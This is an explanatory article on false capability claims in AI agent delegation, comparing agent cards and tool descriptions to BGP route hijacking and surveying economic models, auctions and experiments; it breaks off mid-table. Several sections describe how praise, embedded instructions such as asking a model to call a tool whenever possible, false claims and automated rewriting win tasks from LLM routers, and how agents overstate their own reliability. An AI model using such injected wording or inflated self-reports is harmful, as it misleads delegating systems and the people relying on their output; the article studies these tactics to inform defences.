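# Self-reported capability in AI agent delegation: how one false claim can capture a system, and what Internet routing shows about the defences

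## How agents choose other agents and how networks choose routes

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model plans a piece of work, acts through other software, checks the result and repeats the cycle. Many agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, which is called delegation. The *delegating agent* hands over a task, a *provider agent* offers to do tasks for others, and a *router*, often itself a language model, assigns each task to a provider agent.

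Routers can seldom inspect the inner workings of candidate agents, so they rely mostly on what provider agents state about their own competence, confidence or cost. Such a statement is a *capability claim*. It can be false because someone lied or because the agent's underlying model produced an inaccurate self-assessment. If routers act on false claims, the result may be *capture*, in which one provider agent's claims determine where most tasks go or how the whole system plans.

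Internet routing has worked in a similar way for decades. Networks find routes to one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces the addresses it can reach, and the others, by default, accept the announcement without checking it. False announcements have diverted traffic many times, and operators have had years to try remedies. There is no comparable record yet for AI agents, so routing is worth studying alongside them, even where the comparison is loose.

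### One delegated task, from start to finish

Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, describes a planning agent that has to review a contract. The planner runs on a capable model and has a budget. Instead of doing all the work itself, it looks for another agent to summarise the indemnification clauses, which set out which party covers whose losses.

The planner first splits the job into pieces. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as also passing on authority and responsibility, and matching each piece to someone who can do it. The paper gives an agent four options for each piece: do the work itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, go to an agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with. Capability claims matter most in the last case, because the delegating agent has no past experience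 with that agent to check them against.

The delegating agent then searches for candidates. Many systems do this through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which more than 150 organisations support, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Under A2A, an agent describes itself in an *agent card*, a machine-readable file with its name, skills and address. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to get a card. If the delegating agent knows the provider's domain, it can fetch the file from a fixed location there. A developer can also write the details into the delegating agent's configuration in advance. Finally, the delegating agent can query a *registry*, a directory of agents or tools, with a request such as "agents that generate images and support streaming". The planner in Mittal's example isn't looking for a particular provider,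 so it uses a registry.

There is no common standard for searching a registry of agents by skill. *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms* (Jimenez, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen ways of finding agents and tools, and by its table only six allow even a partial search by what an agent can do. One of the six is the Agent Directory Service from AGNTCY, an open-source project for agent infrastructure. Each record in it carries skill labels from a fixed taxonomy of more than a hundred skills. When somebody publishes a record, the service extracts the labels and announces them across a distributed index, so that a query for a skill leads to the server that holds the record. The survey lists no trust mechanism for this service, and a wrong label would spread through the index in the same way as a correct one.

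The planner now has several cards and reads their skill entries. Ghumare, writing for developers who want their agents to get work, notes that a routing agent reads the skills list when it decides whether to send a task, and calls the examples in it "closer to product copy than to documentation". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, hands tasks to subagents partly based on the description in each subagent's file, and Anthropic suggests that users add phrases like "use PROACTIVELY" or "MUST BE USED" to make it delegate more often. This is legitimate when one developer owns both sides, but it does suggest that a provider can win more tasks by editing a sentence, without changing the agent behind it.

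After choosing a provider, the planner authenticates itself, opens a connection and sends the contract text. A2A gives the task an identifier and a state, such as "submitted", "working" or "completed". The protocol treats the provider agent as opaque, so the planner sees the card, the task identifier and the changes of state, but not the provider's model, tools, memory or plan. The provider agent also sets the state, so "completed" is another self-report, meaning that the provider considers the task done. By then, an unknown provider has the client's contract, regardless of the quality of the work.

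In Mittal's example, the provider returns a well-organised but wrong summary within seconds. It runs on a smaller, cheaper model that writes fluent legal prose but loses track of which party indemnifies which. The planner receives no error message or timeout, so it adds the summary to the review. Errors become more likely in longer chains. Mittal calculates that three agents in a row, each right 85% of the time, give a correct final answer only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). This assumes that every step must be right and that the agents' errors are independent, but the errors of agents built on similar models may well be correlated.

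How much this matters depends on whether anyone can check the output. Tomašev and colleagues separate tasks whose output is easy to check, such as formal proofs, from open-ended tasks such as research, where the delegating agent needs either a trustworthy provider or resource-intensive oversight. Summarising legal clauses is closer to the second group, because the surest way to check a summary is to read the clauses again, which is the work the planner delegated.

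Jimenez and colleagues also describe a typical seven-step sequence for contacting an agent: resolve the address, fetch the host's description, fetch the agent's description, find out what authentication the agent requires, authenticate, set up the connection, and begin. None of these steps tests whether the agent can do the job.

### What a card and a tool description contain

The agent card format has little room for such information. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1 of the protocol, lists every field. A card must have a name, a description, a version, the addresses and transport methods for reaching the agent, the kinds of data the agent accepts and returns, and a list of skills. It may also include the provider's organisation, security requirements, signatures and an icon. Each skill must have an identifier, a name, a description and some keywords, and may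 include example requests.

The card's required "capabilities" field has a slightly misleading name, because it covers protocol features, such as whether the agent can stream its answer in pieces. A client that relies on a false entry there will probably find out on the first call. The skills list covers competence, and Google Cloud defines skills as "behaviors that the agent is likely to succeed at". The format has no standard field for how likely success is, on which inputs, or according to whose test.

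The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how an agent uses a tool, such as a database or a weather service, while A2A governs how one agent delegates to another. Many systems use both. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specification gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`. Its description is one sentence about getting current weather information for a location, and its input schema, which formally defines what the caller must supply, requires a city name or zip code. The client software fetches the list of tools from the server, and the language model picks one based on the descriptions. The client then calls that tool and returns the result to the model.

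A tool may also have an output schema, which lets the client check the structure of the answer. In a second weather example, the schema requires a number for temperature, a string for conditions and a number for humidity. An answer of 22.5 degrees would pass that check even if the actual temperature were below freezing. The specification does require clients to treat a tool's annotations, which are optional notes on how it behaves, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but that person would usually have to judge the tool by much the same description that the model read.

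Mittal compares A2A cards, MCP tools and the function-calling formats of language model vendors, and finds the same gap in all of them. Each describes how to invoke a capability, but none has a place for how often the result is correct, how accuracy changes with the input, what evidence supports the claim or when the claim expires. In Mittal's notation, provider *i* has a true reliability *rᵢ*, the probability of a correct result on some class of tasks. It advertises a single bit, *aᵢ*, which records whether the skill is on its list. The caller sees *aᵢ* but never *rᵢ*, and two agents with reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.40 can publish identical cards.

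A developer could fill the gap privately with an A2A extension, an extra block of data with its own definition, which could hold a success rate. But a router would have to support the extension, and the provider would still supply the number. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) cites A2A's guidance that clients should treat extension data from outside parties as untrusted input.

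There are still decent reasons for the present design. Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) write in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* that the agent card makes discovery and delegation efficient "without exhaustive probing". A delegating agent that tested fifty candidates before each small task would do more work on testing than on the task. Mittal points out that test results also go out of date, because a provider can replace the model behind a card without changing the card. Inside one company, where the same team writes the cards and answers for the results, a plain description may be enough, but problems start when strangers can also publish cards.

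### Competence, confidence and cost

A claim of competence is a statement that an agent can handle a class of tasks, such as summarising indemnification clauses. The provider agent's developer or operator usually writes it before any particular task exists, and routers read it when they draw up a list of candidates or choose from one. A single claim may therefore influence thousands of decisions, and it can stay in place long after the agent has changed.

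Confidence concerns a single case. The model produces the claim while it is running, perhaps as a bid before the work ("I can do this, 90% sure") or as a score attached to the answer. A router uses it to decide which agent to use, which of several answers to keep, or whether to call in a stronger model. Neither A2A nor MCP has a standard field for it. In A2A, a developer can put a number in a message's free-form metadata, but both sides need to agree on what it means. Even an honest provider may get the number wrong. Tomašev and colleagues cite a series of studies in which language models remain overconfident when their facts are wrong. Such models lack *calibration*, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. When an agent is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it marks as 90% certain are right.

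Cost claims cover money, computing time and the number of tokens, which are the word fragments vendors use to measure language model usage. An operator may publish a fixed price, or the agent may estimate the cost of a given job. The router reads the figure before it assigns the task, and the figure must again come from outside the card's standard fields. Cost is the easiest of the three claims to check afterwards, because it can be compared with the bill. Checking confidence requires many answers with known outcomes, and a claim of competence may go unchallenged until someone examines the work closely.

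Reid Smith published an early scheme for this kind of choice, the Contract Net Protocol, in 1980. A node with work to hand out acts as manager and broadcasts a task announcement with a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet and a deadline. Other nodes compare the announcement with their own resources and send bids describing what they could bring to the task. The manager awards the contract to the bid it rates best, and the winner may split the task and become a manager itself. Smith intended the protocol for the parts of a single problem-solving system, such as a network of sensors that track vehicles together. These nodes share a goal, so none would gain by exaggerating. Smith could therefore assume honest bids, and the protocol has no step for testing them.

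A2A reverses the order, so the provider publishes its claim before the task arrives. It still relies on the assumption that providers are honest. Mittal calls this assumption an inheritance from "a friendlier era of distributed computing", and the description seems to fit BGP too.

### How the Internet picks a route

The Internet consists of more than 70,000 *autonomous systems* (AS), networks that are each run by one organisation, such as an Internet provider, a cloud company or a university. Each AS has its own number and typically holds one or more *prefixes*, blocks of Internet addresses that it announces as a unit. In the prefix 198.18.0.0/22, the 22 means that all addresses in the block share the first 22 of their 32 bits. The other 10 bits can vary, so the block has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, addresses. A larger number after the slash means a smaller, more specific block, so a /24 has 256 addresses.

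To receive traffic, an autonomous system sends its neighbours an announcement that contains the prefix and its own number. A neighbour that accepts the announcement adds its own number to the front and passes it on to its other neighbours. The growing list of numbers, called the AS path, shows the route that traffic would take back to the source. It also lets a network prevent loops by discarding any announcement that already contains its own number. An announcement can reach most of the world within minutes, although the original system sent it to only a few neighbours.

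A router, the device that forwards data packets, may receive several announcements that cover the same address. If their prefixes differ in size, the router always uses the most specific one. If the prefixes are identical, it first applies its operator's preferences, which tend to favour paying customers over other neighbours, and then breaks any tie by choosing the shortest AS path.

Suppose a hospital, AS 64500, rightfully holds 198.18.0.0/22 and announces it. A small company abroad, AS 64510, announces 198.18.2.0/24, a quarter of the hospital's block, to which it has no right. A university network somewhere between them receives both:

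- 198.18.0.0/22, with the path 64501, 64500
- 198.18.2.0/24, with the path 64503, 64507, 64509, 64510

A student's computer now sends a packet to 198.18.2.7. Both prefixes cover that address, but the /24 is more specific, so the packet goes to the company abroad. The hospital's path is half as long, but path length doesn't affect the choice. A packet to 198.18.1.7 still reaches the hospital, because only the /22 covers that address. Every network that accepts the /24 makes the same choice, so the hospital loses the traffic they send to 256 of its 1,024 addresses.

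If the company had announced the whole /22 instead, the two announcements would have been equally specific, and networks would have chosen between them by operator preference and path length. The university would probably have stayed with the hospital, while networks closer to the company switched. A false announcement of the same prefix therefore diverts traffic from only some networks, while a more specific one diverts all traffic to the addresses it covers. The hospital can respond by announcing 198.18.2.0/24 itself, which restores the tie and wins back the networks nearest to it. Announcing an even more specific prefix would help little, because most operators discard announcements more specific than a /24.

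BGP itself does not check whether AS 64510 has any right to the addresses or whether the path it reports is real. Operators can add filters and signatures, but the basic protocol works without them. The company's intent makes no difference to the result, because a typing error in a configuration file produces the same announcement and the same diversion.

In both BGP and the planner's registry, a party describes what it can deliver, intermediaries spread the description, and a distant chooser acts on it. BGP's preference for more specific routes may also have a counterpart in agent delegation. Given one agent that "handles legal documents" and another that "summarises indemnification clauses in commercial contracts", an agent router has good reason to send the clauses to the second. But every network router follows this preference as a fixed rule, while in a language model it is at most a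 tendency, and only experiments can determine how strong it is.

A deeper difference is that each prefix has a rightful holder on record, so a third party can look up whether a network is entitled to announce it. Nobody owns the task of summarising clauses, so any number of agents may truthfully claim to do it. An A2A card can carry a signature, which AGNTCY says lets a client confirm the domain the card came from, but that signature does not show whether the agent is any good. A false route that sends traffic into a dead end is also noticed quickly, because websites become unreachable and people complain within minutes, whereas the planner's wrong summary looked just like a right one. The table therefore pairs parts of the two systems by the role they play, and the fit is loosest in the row for path length.

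| Role | Internet routing | Agent delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Party that makes the claim | Autonomous system | Provider agent |
| The claim itself | BGP announcement | Agent card or tool description |
| What the claim covers | Prefix | Class of task |
| What decides between equal claims | Operator's preference, then path length | Claimed quality or price |
| What spreads the claim | Neighbouring networks | Registry |
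| What makes the choice | Network router | Router, often a language model |

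## Economic models of agents that describe themselves

The damage a false capability claim does depends on how a router uses claims to choose an agent. In an invented example, ten agents offer the same service. Nine report their true success rates, which run from 0.74 to 0.90 in steps of 0.02. The tenth claims 0.99, but its true rate is only 0.55.

If the router always picks the highest claim and all ten agents are honest, it sends every task to the one with a success rate of 0.90. When the tenth agent falsely claims 0.99, it gets every task instead, and the success rate drops from 0.90 to 0.55. A claim of 0.91 would have had the same effect.

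If the router shares out tasks in proportion to the claims, the tenth agent's lie raises its share from 7% to 12% and lowers the overall success rate from 0.804 to 0.791. Real routers probably fall somewhere in between, favouring the top claim. One way to model this is to raise every claim to a power, here the 20th, before dividing the tasks.

| Rule | Success, all honest | Success, one liar | Liar's share of tasks |
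|---|---|---|---|
| Highest claim | 0.90 | 0.55 | 100% |
| Proportional to the 20th power of the claim | 0.87 | 0.64 | 72% |
| Proportional to the claim | 0.80 | 0.79 | 12% |
| Random choice | 0.79 | 0.79 | 10% |

Proportional sharing loses almost ten percentage points when everyone is honest, because it keeps sending work to weaker agents. It beats the highest-claim rule only if the chance of such a liar is above roughly 28%. With the liar present, proportional sharing (0.791) does slightly worse than random choice (0.793), so the router would do better to ignore the claims.

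### The market for lemons

Mittal finds a different problem when callers, unlike the routers in this example, do not accept what they read as true. Mittal's model adapts George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), in which buyers cannot tell good used cars from bad ones, so they offer the price of an average car. The owners of good cars then withdraw from the market.

Mittal's market has two types of provider, strong and weak, which differ in how often they succeed. Each provider knows its own type, but callers see only its advertisement, which they use to estimate its success rate. The higher their estimate, the more the provider earns, through more work or higher fees. The gain from overclaiming, *g*, is what a provider earns when callers believe it is strong minus what it earns when they believe it is weak.

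If advertisements are free and nobody checks them, they carry no information. Mittal proves this by contradiction. If one wording led callers to expect better work than another, every provider with the less persuasive wording could switch at no cost and earn more, so none would keep it. Callers who understand this disregard the wording and assume average quality. If half of the providers succeed 92% of the time and half succeed 55% of the time, callers expect a 73.5% success rate from every provider.

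No single liar captures this market, because callers discount all claims equally, but providers lose the incentive to improve. Suppose a provider can pay to become strong, for example by running a better model or testing its agent more carefully. Callers can't see the improvement, so the provider earns the same as before and has lost the money it spent. Every provider faces the same calculation, so none invests and only weak ones remain. This result assumes that reliability raises a provider's income only through what callers believe in advance. If clients notice good work and come back, a provider has a reason to invest even if its advertisement is worthless.

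Strong providers may also leave if they can earn more elsewhere. But Mittal shows that if the price for average quality is at least what a strong provider could earn outside, everyone stays and quality remains mixed. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (2026) identifies the critical payment rate that stops a market with many levels of quality from falling to the lowest. Suppose sellers' qualities are evenly spread between 40 and 100, sellers refuse any offer below their own quality, and buyers offer 1.2 times the average quality. The average is 70, so the first offer is 84, and sellers above 84 leave. The average then falls to 62 and the next offer to about 74, and the offer eventually settles at 60. If buyers had offered exactly the average, only the sellers at 40 would have remained. So a registry full of free claims could well end up with mediocre providers rather than only the worst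 ones.

### When a test separates good agents from bad

The usual remedy in economics is screening, a test that strong providers can pass more cheaply than weak ones. A caller might send a contract whose correct summary it already knows, or a third party might test the agent and sign the result. In the notation of Mittal's appendix, a strong provider pays *c_H* to obtain such a credential and a weak one pays *c_H* + *c*, where *c* is the extra cost of faking. An equilibrium in which the credential separates the two types exists if and only if

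*c_H* ≤ *g* and *c* > *g* − *c_H*.

The gain from a strong reputation must be at least what the credential costs a strong provider, but less than what it costs a weak one. The main text of the paper gives a shorter condition, *c* > *g*, which is exact only if the test costs strong providers nothing. If *g* is 0.37 and *c_H* is 0.10, an extra faking cost of 0.28 is enough, even though it is less than *g*. A test that costs strong providers 0.40 fails however hard it is to fake, because nobody would take it.

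Even when the condition holds, the market could remain in a state where nobody takes the test. Mittal rules this out with the intuitive criterion, a standard refinement in game theory. It assumes that callers who see an unexpected credential will conclude that only a strong provider would have bothered to get it.

I think a bigger difficulty with the model is its assumption that providers know their own type. Mittal argues elsewhere in the paper that the typical false claim comes from an agent that is sincerely wrong about itself. A high cost of faking can't deter that agent, since it doesn't know that it is faking. The test can still exclude the agent, but only if the agent fails it, so the test has to detect weakness and not just raise the cost of faking.

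Reputation can add to the penalty for overclaiming. Suppose callers detect a false claim with probability *p* in each period, and the provider values next period's income at a fraction *δ* of this period's. Mittal puts the expected loss at around *δpg*/(1 − *δ*), where *g* is the gain from lying. With a 5% chance of detection, the loss is 0.95*g* if *δ* is 0.95 and almost 5*g* if *δ* is 0.99. But a provider that can return under a new name has little future income at stake under the old one, so the threat of losing that income may hardly affect it.

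Mittal illustrates the theorems with a simulation. Strong providers succeed 92% of the time and weak ones 55%, so the difference, *g*, is 0.37. Each provider has its own cost of becoming strong, and in each round it chooses whether to invest and what to claim. At the start, half of them have invested. When claims are free, callers' success rate falls to 55% within a few rounds. When *c* is 1.5 times *g*, the rate stays near 92%, and 58% of providers invest, almost exactly the share the formula predicts. When Mittal varies *c*, the success rate jumps from about 65% to 92% as *c* passes *g*.

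All of these inputs are assumptions. The simulation queries no language model and assumes a perfect judge of correct answers, so it only checks the algebra. The jump is sharp because every provider has the same gain from overclaiming and the same cost of faking. Both would vary in a real market, so the change would presumably be more gradual.

### Errors along a chain

The simulation also follows tasks down chains of agents, where errors multiply. If free claims have lowered every agent's accuracy to 0.55, a chain of five gives a correct answer only about 5% of the time. In the screened market the figure is above 80%, but that reflects both better agents and a check after each step that catches half of the errors. By the same arithmetic, better agents alone would give 66%, and checks alone 28%.

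The earlier figure of 61% for three agents that are each right 85% of the time assumes that their errors are independent. Without that assumption, their joint success rate could be anywhere from 55%, if no two agents ever fail on the same task, to 85%, if they all fail on the same tasks. If errors are independent, replacing one of the three with an overclaimer whose true rate is 55% lowers the joint rate to 40%. A router that uses the overclaimer's stated rate of 99% would calculate 72%.

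### Auctions for honest prices

Price is easier to handle than competence, at least in theory. Suppose three agents could do a job at costs of 4, 6 and 9 dollars. If the delegating agent pays the lowest bidder its asking price, the cheapest agent has a reason to ask for 5.99 dollars instead of 4. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) describes this incentive to overbid as the basic weakness of pay-as-bid auctions.

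In a second-price auction, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the second-lowest bid. If all three agents bid honestly, the one whose cost is 4 dollars wins, receives 6 and makes a profit of 2. A higher bid could not raise its payment, and a bid above 6 would lose it the job. Underbidding doesn't help the others. If the agent whose cost is 6 dollars bids 3, it wins, receives 4 and loses 2. Each agent therefore does best to bid its true cost, whatever the others do. To get honest bids, the delegating agent pays 2 dollars more than the work costs.

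In agent workflows, the cost of one step may depend on which provider did the previous step. A provider that has already processed a long document can reuse that work, while a new one has to process it again. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction for this case, called STAR. Each provider reports its cost per unit of work. STAR compares whole assignments of tasks to providers, including the repeated processing, and picks the one with the lowest total score. A provider never gets more work by reporting a higher cost, and honest bidding depends on this property.

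STAR pays a provider its reported cost for the work it gets, plus a bonus for the work it would still have got at higher reports. Suppose a provider's true cost is 2 per unit, and it gets 10 units if it reports up to 3, 4 units if it reports between 3 and 5, and nothing above that. If it reports honestly, it receives 20 for its cost, plus a bonus of 10 × 1 for the reports between 2 and 3 and 4 × 2 for those between 3 and 5. The total is 38, for a profit of 18. If it reports 4, it gets 4 units and a payment of 20, and its profit falls to 12. If it reports 1, it gets the same 10 units and the same 38, and no other false report would earn it more profit than the honest one.

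STAR also adds a markup to each reported cost, based on what the user knows in advance about the provider's likely costs. If a provider's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between *a* and some upper limit, a report of *c* counts as 2*c* − *a*. A reported cost of 4 therefore counts as 7 if *a* is 1, but only as 5 if *a* is 3. The markup steers work away from providers who would have to be paid a lot to report honestly. In synthetic tests against an equally truthful auction with no markup, STAR cut the user's payments by 22% to 31% when the providers' cost distributions differed strongly, and by 1.5% to 3.3% when they were uniform. The savings come out of providers' profits. In one set of runs, payments fell by 27% even though the work cost about 15% more.

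None of this addresses the lemons problem, because STAR takes competence as given. The user decides before the auction which providers can do each task. An agent running a small, weak model could get onto that list with a false claim. Because the model is cheap to run, the agent can then report its cost honestly and win the work on price.

### Paying for results

*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adds competence to the auction. Each provider submits its cost and its predicted probability of success. If a correct answer is worth *V* to the buyer, the provider's score is *V* times the probability, minus the cost, and the provider with the highest positive score wins. The buyer then evaluates the answer. The winner receives *V* if the answer passes and nothing if it fails, and in both cases it pays the buyer the runner-up's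 score. A provider can win the task by inflating its prediction, but doing so doesn't raise its payment.

The paper's simulation, with *V* set to 20, illustrates the effect on an overclaimer. The strongest seller succeeds 95% of the time at a cost of 13.8, for a score of 5.25. The weakest succeeds 38% of the time at a cost of 9, for an honest score of −1.45. If the weakest claims near-certain success and wins, it receives on average about 7.55 for correct answers, pays 5.25 to the buyer and spends 9 on the work, so it loses 6.70 per task. The buyer gains 5.25 on average, slightly more than the 4.81 it gains under honest bidding. When the evaluation is accurate, the buyer's expected gain always equals the runner-up's score, and the runner-up is now the strongest seller.

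A seller whose answer fails owes the buyer money, but an unknown provider could simply not pay, so Chen and colleagues suggest a reserve that sellers fund in advance. The auction also needs a good evaluator. If the buyer's evaluator favours fluent prose and passes 95% of the weak seller's answers, the seller gains 4.75 per task without lying about its chance of passing, and the buyer loses about 6.20. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the total loss that grows with the size of such errors. But their auction elicits a provider's honest estimate of its chance of passing the evaluation, which may be quite different from its chance of being right.

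The auction was also tested on RouterBench, a dataset with the answers and costs of many language models. With 11 of those models as sellers, it beat five centralised routers on all six benchmarks, in some cases narrowly. Each seller's bid came from a small network that the researchers had trained to predict correct answers, and no seller tried to cheat. The test therefore shows how well the auction routes among honest providers, but gives little evidence of whether it resists false claims.

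### Whether prompts break the auction

The second-price auction is a special case of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. Under VCG, participants report how much they value each possible outcome, and the mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each participant then pays for the harm its presence causes the others. Its payoff therefore equals the total value for everyone minus an amount it cannot influence. It gains most when the mechanism maximises the true total, which an honest report brings about. *IEMAS* (2026), a proposal for routing in open networks of agents, includes this derivation for clients who report what a task is worth to them.

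Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), argues that VCG fails for language model agents. The same model may prefer outcome A under one prompt and outcome B under another, so it has no single true preference to report. Guo's theorem states that, for any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts lets at least one agent profit more by lying than by telling the truth.

The proof fails because its payment formula has the opposite sign from the standard VCG formula. Suppose that under its current prompt an agent values A at 5 and B at 3, while the others together value A at 10 and B at 7. The mechanism picks A, and the agent pays nothing. If the agent instead reports the preferences it would have under a different prompt, say 1 for A and 6 for B, the mechanism picks B, by 13 to 11. Under standard VCG, the agent then pays 3, the others' loss from the switch to B, and its payoff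 drops from 5 to 0. Under the proof's formula, it receives 3 instead, and its payoff rises from 5 to 6. With the correct sign, the agent can do no better than report its preferences under its current prompt.

Part of Guo's concern still holds. An agent may bid under one prompt and work under another, and whoever writes the prompt can choose the agent's preferences. VCG gives the agent a reason to report the preferences its prompt gives it, which may differ from those of the person it acts for.

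Language models may not bid honestly even when honesty is optimal. Guo recommends mechanisms with simple steps, such as accepting or rejecting a posted price, and estimates from a benchmark of strategic games that GPT-4 would still depart from the best choice up to about 16% of the time. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested bidding directly, in auctions where three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90 and the winner paid the second-highest bid. In 30 auctions with each of two models, the agent with the highest value won every time. With Llama 4 Scout, that agent always bid exactly 90. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it did so only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. These deviations did not affect the outcome, because every bid stayed above the runner-up's value of 65. Against a rival who bid 80, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90. Both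 models are far behind the current best, so the difference between them may not be much of a guide to newer agents.

### Networks that profit from attracting traffic

In all of these auctions, a provider cares only about its payment and its costs, but in Internet routing the traffic itself has value. Goldberg and Halevi (2008), in *Rational ASes and Traffic Attraction*, note that a network may want more traffic out of greed, because other networks pay it to carry their traffic, or out of malice, because it can then drop, modify or forge packets. In a longer study, *Rationality and Traffic Attraction*, Goldberg, Halevi and colleagues (2008) worked out when such networks would still announce their paths honestly.

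Path verification lets a network announce a path only if its neighbour really announced the rest of that path to it. Earlier work showed that this is enough to keep networks honest if they care only about where their own outgoing traffic goes. Goldberg and colleagues showed that this result no longer holds when networks also value incoming traffic.

In the basic example, a network *b* has two real paths to a destination. Path Q is worth 10 points to *b* and path R only 1. A neighbour, *a*, will send its traffic through *b* only if *b* announces R, and that traffic is worth 100 points to *b*. If *b* announces and uses Q, it earns 10. If it announces and uses R, it earns 101. But if it announces R and sends the traffic over Q, it earns 110. Path verification doesn't prevent this, because *b* did receive an announcement for each path.

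A network can also gain by spoiling a competitor's offer. In another of the paper's examples, a customer prefers to send its traffic through network *n*, but network *m* wants that traffic. So *m* tells *n* about a false path through the customer, and *n* adopts it because it prefers routes through *m*. The customer can no longer use *n*, because *n*'s path now contains the customer's own number and would form a loop, so the customer has to go through *m*. This works even if every network chooses paths only by which neighbour offers them.

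Goldberg and colleagues needed severe conditions to guarantee that, under the most general kind of traffic attraction, no network gains a better stable outcome by lying. Besides a technical condition that keeps routing stable, every network must choose routes based only on which neighbour offers them, and must offer each neighbour either all of its routes or none. The networks also need path verification or a weaker check that exposes false loops. The researchers call such restrictions unrealistic. Choosing by neighbour makes the rest of the announced path irrelevant, which removes much of the reason to lie about it. An agent router could similarly protect itself by ignoring capability claims, but without another source of information it would have to choose at random.

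Bush (2011), in *Do Not Complicate Routing Security with Voodoo Economics*, disputed a common assumption in this kind of work, that providers prefer routes through their customers to routes through peers, which are networks that exchange traffic without charge. According to Bush, several of the largest providers have preferred peers for decades. He was criticising a later paper that Goldberg co-wrote, but parts of the 2008 study rest on the same assumption. The objection weakens guarantees of honesty more than examples of lying, because a guarantee is only useful if real networks meet its conditions, while one plausible network is enough to show that a lie can benefit the liar.

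The 2008 model also leaves out payments between networks as a way to change their incentives, so it doesn't rule out restoring honesty with a well-designed payment. The auctions for agents do include payments, so they can show what happens when a bidder wants the traffic.

### When the liar wants the task or its data

A provider that summarises a contract also gets to read it. In the earlier example, three bidders had costs of 4, 6 and 9 dollars. If the 6-dollar agent would pay 5 dollars to see the contract, its net cost is 1 dollar, so its best bid is 1 dollar. It wins, receives 4 dollars, and comes out 3 dollars ahead, counting the value of seeing the contract. The auction has worked as designed, and it has given the contract to the bidder with the strongest outside interest in it. The deal looks like a bargain to the delegating agent, which pays 4 dollars instead of 6.

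Payment by result makes overclaiming more expensive for an incompetent provider. The weak seller in Chen and colleagues' simulation loses 6.70 per task by overclaiming, so it would overclaim only if the task or the data were worth more than that. A larger penalty could raise this threshold, but whoever sets it would have to know what the data are worth to a spy. A competent spy would pay no penalty, because the evaluator checks only the answer, not what the provider does with the contract afterwards.

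Economic models can identify thresholds like these and show that a proposed rule fails even when everyone behaves as assumed, but they can't supply real values for their inputs. Mittal's gain from overclaiming and the sellers in Chen and colleagues' simulation are invented, and neither paper measures how much a false claim earns in a live market. Economic models also can't determine which rule a language model follows when it routes tasks by reading agent cards. The language model has no written rule, and in the ten-agent example the same liar gets anywhere from 12% to 100% of the tasks, depending on how strongly the router favours the boldest claim. Researchers have to give real language models competing descriptions and count how often they choose each one.

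## Experiments on descriptions that win tasks

Researchers have mostly run this kind of count on tools, because two tools can be identical except for their listings. If a language model chooses one more often, the reason must be the wording or position of its listing.

Wording can win a task in several ways. Praise such as "world-class" may sway a model's choice without stating anything that can be checked. A description may also contain an instruction, such as to choose this tool over all others, which a model may follow when it should only read it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A description may also make a false claim, such as an invented user count or size limit, which the model can't check while it is choosing. A registry can delete praise, and a host can try to stop its model from following instructions in listings, but exposing a false claim requires testing the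 tool or looking up its record.

### One added sentence

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could answer it. They added a copy of that tool with an edited description and ran every case twice, once with each tool listed first.

The most effective single sentence called the tool the best for its purpose and asked the model to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited copy correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. (The percentages need not add up to 100, because a model could call both tools or neither.)

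Faghih and colleagues also tested the praise and the instruction in that sentence separately, along with several factual claims. The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited copy to correct uses of the original.

| What the added sentence did | Type | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the tool the most effective | Praise | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Asked the model to call it whenever possible | Instruction | 3.0 | 2.0 |
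| Did both | Mixed | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Said the tool was actively maintained | Checkable claim | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Named Google as the developer | Checkable claim | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Claimed over 100,000 users | Checkable claim | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Praise and the instruction each worked alone, and praise worked somewhat better in both models. The maintenance claim is in a way more worrying, because the researchers simply added it to copies of benchmark tools, and GPT-4.1 used those copies four times as often. A router that could see a tool's update history could have caught the false claim, but these models saw only the text.

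When the researchers combined most of these edits with a longer description and a usage example, the ratios rose to about 12 and 11. They also compared ten models and found that the sentence mixing praise and instruction helped in all of them, but by very different amounts. With ToolACE-2-8B, the ratio was only 3.4 to 1. OpenAI's o4-mini used the edited tool correctly in 87% of cases and the original in none, although it is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

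### Rewriting a listing until it wins

A provider can use automated trial and error to find a description that works. In *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a second language model revises a tool's name and description for up to ten rounds, based on how often the router picks the tool. The test used ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real tools and 100 requests for each task. Without edits, a tool got about 20% of the requests on average.

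Sneh and colleagues also tried a fixed text adapted from the earlier experiments, with praise, an instruction and invented endorsements. As a defence, they had the router's model rewrite every description in neutral language before choosing. These are the average shares that the edited tool received:

| Model choosing the tool | Repeated rewriting | Same, with neutral wording | Fixed text | Same, with neutral wording |
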